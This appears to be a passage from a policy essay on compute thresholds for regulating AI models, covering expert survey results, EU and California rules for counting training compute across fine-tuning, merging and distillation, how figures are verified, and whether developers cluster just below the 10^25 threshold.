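A spending test is also easier to apply than a compute test if developers keep changing how they train. But it would miss a dangerous model from a company that spends little, and such models become more likely as the compute needed for a given ability falls. It would probably also miss a hazardous biological model built by a university. Spending is a good way to find the companies that can afford safety work and are most likely to reach new abilities first. But it is an even weaker indicator than compute of which of their models are dangerous, so regulators would still need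 capability tests.

### What experts thought in 2024

The Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed experts on such questions in autumn 2024 (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). They invited 379 people, of whom 166 took part and 116 finished. Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

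| Statement about compute thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Regulators should not use them alone to decide that a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| A company that exceeds one should do further risk assessments | 0.97 |
| They should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

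The experts agreed much more about how not to use compute thresholds than about whether to have them. The statement that some thresholds should use training compute divided them more than any other in the survey. They supported thresholds based on capabilities much more strongly (an average of 1.13), but they also agreed (1.21) that the limits of existing tests make such thresholds hard to set and apply.

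On average, people from private companies were slightly against using compute to select models for scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else was in favour (0.79). Companies would have to pay for the scrutiny, which may explain some of the difference. The comparison may also rest on few people, since all ten averages that Schuett and colleagues give for the two groups could have come from as few as 12 people from private companies and 33 others.

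In a separate public consultation with 45 participants, 26 wanted compute thresholds only alongside other kinds of threshold, 3 thought they were enough by themselves and 4 strongly opposed them. Schuett and colleagues warn that their questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable, since they never asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool. The survey began within days of o1's release, so most answers probably reflect the years when pre-training was the main source of progress.

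### Why nobody has measured the error rate

Expert opinion is a poor substitute for a measured error rate, but measuring one would require a way to tell which models are dangerous. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) contrasts AI with aviation, where long records of accidents and known causes of failure let engineers quantify risk. AI has no comparable record for the disasters these laws are meant to prevent. A model that has done no harm may be harmless, or nobody may have tried to misuse it yet.

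Capability tests could provide a list of dangerous models, but researchers disagree about which results count as dangerous. How dangerous a model is can also change after it is tested. One that finds software flaws is less of a threat once companies have used similar models to fix them. And a regulator that tests only models above the threshold will find dangerous ones only there, just as police who search only one neighbourhood will find drug dealers only there. The threshold will then seem accurate however many dangerous models fall below it.

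A regulator could avoid that bias by also testing a random sample of models below the line, but none seems to have done so. Dangerous models are probably rare there, so the sample would have to be large. Suppose there are 1,000 models below the line, and the regulator tests 60 of them with an error-free test and finds none dangerous. It can then be about 95% sure that no more than about 50 of the 1,000 are dangerous. To be equally sure that fewer than five are, it would have to test about 450 and again find none.

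## Which computation counts: divided, reused and modified training

Whether a model exceeds a compute threshold depends partly on which computation its developer counts. Developers now rarely train a model in one continuous run. They train it on text generated by another model, merge it with a related model or keep training it after release, and other companies download it and train it further. A regulator needs an aggregation rule to combine this computation into one total, just as the court in *Tasmania v Spence* had to decide whether many small parcels made one large amount.

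Adding separate amounts together makes more sense for training computation than for a drug user's parcels. Someone who has already taken last week's methamphetamine can't sell it, so a total over several weeks is poor evidence of what she could supply. A model keeps most of what it learned in earlier training, so last year's computation still contributes to what it can do.

### What goes into the total

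According to the AI Act's preamble, the "cumulative" total covers activities intended to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller, more specific set of examples.

Erben and colleagues proposed a more exact rule. A computation counts if it directly updates the parameters of the final model, or if it creates training material that depends on the state of the model at that moment. Data cleaning and experiments that the developer abandoned do not count.

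The second question matters for systems like AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while learning from that move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues treat the search as part of the program's training because the games were valuable mainly to the version that played them.

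They would also let developers ignore small items that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. They argue that an error of this size rarely matters because thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten. But it does matter close to a threshold. If a model's full total is 1.2 × 10^25 and small items make up 18% of it, the developer could report 9.8 × 10^24, which is below a threshold of 10^25.

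The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) define the relevant computation more broadly. For the 10^25 threshold, providers should generally count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities.

| Does this computation count? | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters, including fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
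| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Not if other developers could reuse it | Yes, including discarded samples |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can obtain | No | No |
| Training a separate model that acts as a teacher | No | No |
| Training the models that go into a merged model | Yes, with a shared base counted once | Yes |
| Failed experiments | No | No |

The main disagreement is about synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate it if another developer could train on the same text, partly because an auditor would struggle to tell whether a model wrote the text, and if so, which one. They admit that this is hard to reconcile with the preamble, which names synthetic data generation. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples. If a company generates 100 samples and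 trains on the best 10, it must count all 100, because it needed them to find the 10.

The compute used to generate public synthetic data doesn't count, since a developer may not be able to tell that data apart from other text on the internet. That is a sensible practical reason, but it is unrelated to capability, because a model learns just as much from a text that anyone can download as from the same text on a private server.

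The Commission excludes experiments whose only benefit is what engineers learn from them. These experiments improve the final model, but it would be hard to say which later models' totals should include their compute. Evaluations and adversarial tests don't count either, because they only diagnose the model. Safety training does count, because it changes the parameters. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting it, since it is often hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable.

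In theory, this gives a developer just below the threshold a reason to skimp on safety training, though such training usually adds very little computation. The research institute AllenAI used about 5 × 10^20 operations to adjust its Tülu 405B model to human preferences, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for the original training.

Counting takes more care when models are merged. A developer might train a base model with 6 × 10^24 operations, make two specialised copies with another 2.5 × 10^24 each, and average their parameters into one model. Counting the shared base once gives 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Counting it twice would give 1.7 × 10^25, although the developer trained the base only once.

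When developers combine models as separate components of a larger one, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component. Ten models of 10^25 operations each would then count as 10^25 operations, not 10^26. They concede that this could understate the total and say regulators may have to reconsider if developers exploit it. The Commission's approach includes the training behind all the combined parameters. This seems safer, although it will overstate the capability of some models, because merging two models rarely makes the result twice as good.

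### A teacher and a student

Distillation is the hardest case. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and the student can gain much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the computation used to train the teacher.

If a teacher model with 200 billion parameters took 2 × 10^25 operations to train, it is over the EU's threshold. A student model that took 8 × 10^24 operations is also over the threshold only if enough of the teacher's computation counts toward the student's total.

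The student model's total is 8 × 10^24, below the threshold, if none of the teacher's training compute counts toward it, and 2.8 × 10^25, well above the threshold, if all of it does.

The intermediate option is to add only the computation used to generate the teacher's outputs. At two operations per parameter per token, each token from this teacher takes 4 × 10^11 operations. If the student trained on 2.5 trillion of these tokens, generating them adds 10^24 operations and brings the total to 9 × 10^24, still below the threshold. But if the developer kept only a third of the tokens the teacher generated, the teacher generated 7.5 trillion. Counting all of them adds 3 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

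| What the student inherits | Added operations | Student's total | Side of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 8 × 10^24 | Below |
| The outputs it trained on | 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | Below |
| All the outputs, including rejects | 3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Above |
| The teacher's training | 2 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 | Above |

Under the Commission's guidelines, the student model falls in the third row if the outputs stay private and in the first if they are public. Under the rule Erben and colleagues suggest, it falls in the first row either way, provided the outputs are ordinary text that other developers could reuse. The 30% error the Commission tolerates could also move any of the first three totals across the threshold.

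Including the teacher's whole training would put far too many models over the threshold. A developer might use 10^23 operations to distil the same teacher into a small model for mobile phones. The small model's total would then be 2.01 × 10^25, and the law would presume that it matches the best models in the world. If the developer made ten such models, the teacher's training would count ten times.

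Excluding the teacher's training, by contrast, may let a student escape the presumption even if it nearly matches a teacher that the law regulates. Erben and colleagues looked for a compromise, such as attributing to the student only the share of the teacher's training that improved it, but concluded that nobody can measure that share reliably.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. This test avoids the arithmetic because it relies on the model's origin, and the minimum cost exempts the phone model. It probably handles distillation better than any of the four rows, though applying it requires knowing which model was the teacher.

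### One third of the original

A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European businesses start from a model someone else has trained, and that a small modification should not burden them with all the obligations of a developer.

The European Commission therefore treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 to meet that criterion.

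The company may not know the original figure, because developers often keep it secret. If it can't estimate the figure either, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original is a model with systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it is any other general-purpose model.

The rule is usually stricter for a company that doesn't know how much computation was used to train the original model. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 operations to modify a model trained with 9 × 10^25 is far below one third of the original total, but if it doesn't know that total, it exceeds the fallback figure. For a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, one third of the total is 90 times the fallback figure. Companies therefore have a good reason to ask the original developer for the number, but the fallback does not oblige the developer to answer.

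The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of new data takes more computation when the model has more parameters. Under a fixed threshold, a company could become a provider by making a modest change to a very large model. This is a good reason to use a fraction, but a third is high.

DeepSeek-R1 shows how high the one-third threshold is. Its later training used a fifth of the total compute, which was 25% of the compute used before that stage. If a separate company had turned DeepSeek's base model into R1, a rival to OpenAI's o1, it would still have been below the threshold. The Commission could treat such a company as a provider because the criterion is only indicative, but the company would have had little reason to expect that. The Commission says that few modifications currently meet the criterion and that it wrote the rule mainly for the future.

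A company that modifies a model with systemic risk using more than a third of the model's original training compute takes on all the duties for such models, including notification. Its documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the modification.

The guidelines do not cover successive modifications by different companies. If one company adds 20% of the original compute and another later adds the same amount, neither passes the one-third threshold alone, but their combined 40% does. The Commission could compare each addition with the original compute separately, or compare their total.

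The one-third rule doesn't apply when the original provider does the extra training, because the result is legally still the same model. The Commission expects the provider to keep tracking the model's total training compute, even after release. A provider that starts at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^23 every month will pass 10^25 in the eleventh month, and must notify the Commission once it can foresee crossing that threshold. Unlike Australia's federal drug law, which sets time limits on adding parcels together, the EU sets no time limit on adding up training compute.

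California's SB 53 also counts the computation a developer uses after the original training run for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and other material modifications. A company that pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the 10^26 threshold. This rule will matter more if developers keep shifting computation to the later stages of training.

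SB 53 has no one-third rule for firms that modify someone else's model. It counts only the developer's own computing, so a firm that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model seems to stay outside the law. The law's definition of a frontier model doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation, so it is unclear how California would treat the hypothetical student model. Training a student of that size would take far fewer than 10^26 operations anyway, but training a larger one might not.

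### Who checks the figures

Regulators need figures from developers to apply any counting rule. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on what developers report and have no independent technical means of checking it. If a developer divided training among sites or companies, regulators would depend mainly on developers' own figures to notice.

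Requiring two separate estimates, as Erben and colleagues suggested, would help only partly. They acknowledge that an honest developer's two estimates can differ by a factor of two, and that comparing them would not expose a developer who had falsified both. For a model near the threshold, a factor of two could determine whether it is counted as above or below.

Cloud companies hold independent records of how much computing their customers rent. But about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues think it is unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand the records at all. Some developers also own their data centres or are closely tied to the company that owns them, so those records would not be independent.

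An engineer who knows that the company's reported compute figure is wrong may be more useful to the AI Office than a second formula. Erben and colleagues wanted protected channels for whistleblowers, and the AI Office has since launched a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler.

### Do developers stop just below the line?

If developers were adjusting to the EU's threshold, there should be an unusually large number of models just below 10^25. Neither Erben and colleagues nor the Commission reports any developer that held a model there for legal reasons. Erben and colleagues also saw no evidence in 2025 that developers were commonly combining models to get around thresholds. Bertuzzi reported that tens of new models were on course to cross the EU's threshold, so many companies don't seem to be avoiding it.

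This is weak evidence that bunching doesn't happen, because bunching would be very hard to detect. Tuttle found the cluster of American crack cases in more than 50,000 records, and there are far fewer AI models. If researchers knew the exact compute totals of 60 models spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 10^24 and 10^26, they should expect about three between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25. Even if they found six, about twice the expected number, chance alone would produce at least that many about 7% of the time.

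Researchers don't know the exact totals either. An outsider could easily estimate 9 × 10^24 operations for a model that took 6 × 10^24 or 1.3 × 10^25. A model below the threshold isn't suspicious in itself, since developers have reason to save compute regardless of the threshold.

The AI Office is better placed to look for clustering near the threshold, because providers of general-purpose models must document their training compute and give it the figure on request, even if they are below 10^25 FLOP. The office could request the figure from all of them and see where the totals fall. If the Commission raises the threshold, the office could also check whether a cluster moves with it, as Tuttle did with the crack threshold.

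Bunching should also be less common than in drug cases, because a developer who cuts real training compute usually ends up with a weaker model, whereas a dealer who splits a kilogram of cocaine into small loads still has a kilogram to sell. Erben and colleagues count this link between compute and capability as one of the main strengths of compute thresholds.

The strength of this reply depends on how much compute the developer would have to cut. Suppose a tenfold cut raises a model's loss by 12%. A company that had planned a run of 10^26 operations would incur that full increase by cutting to the EU's threshold, which would probably ruin the product. For a company that had planned 1.2 × 10^25, loss would rise by less than 1%. Its customers might never notice, and it would save the cost of compliance and a sixth of its computing bill. If bunching occurs, it is most likely among companies like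 this one, which are already near the threshold and well behind the leaders.

The reply fails altogether if a developer can lower the official total without giving up the benefit of the computation. Better training methods and letting a finished model reason for longer when it answers both do this legitimately. Distillation can do it too, since the hypothetical student model benefits from all 2 × 10^25 operations that went into its teacher, but under the Commission's rule those operations count only toward the teacher's total.
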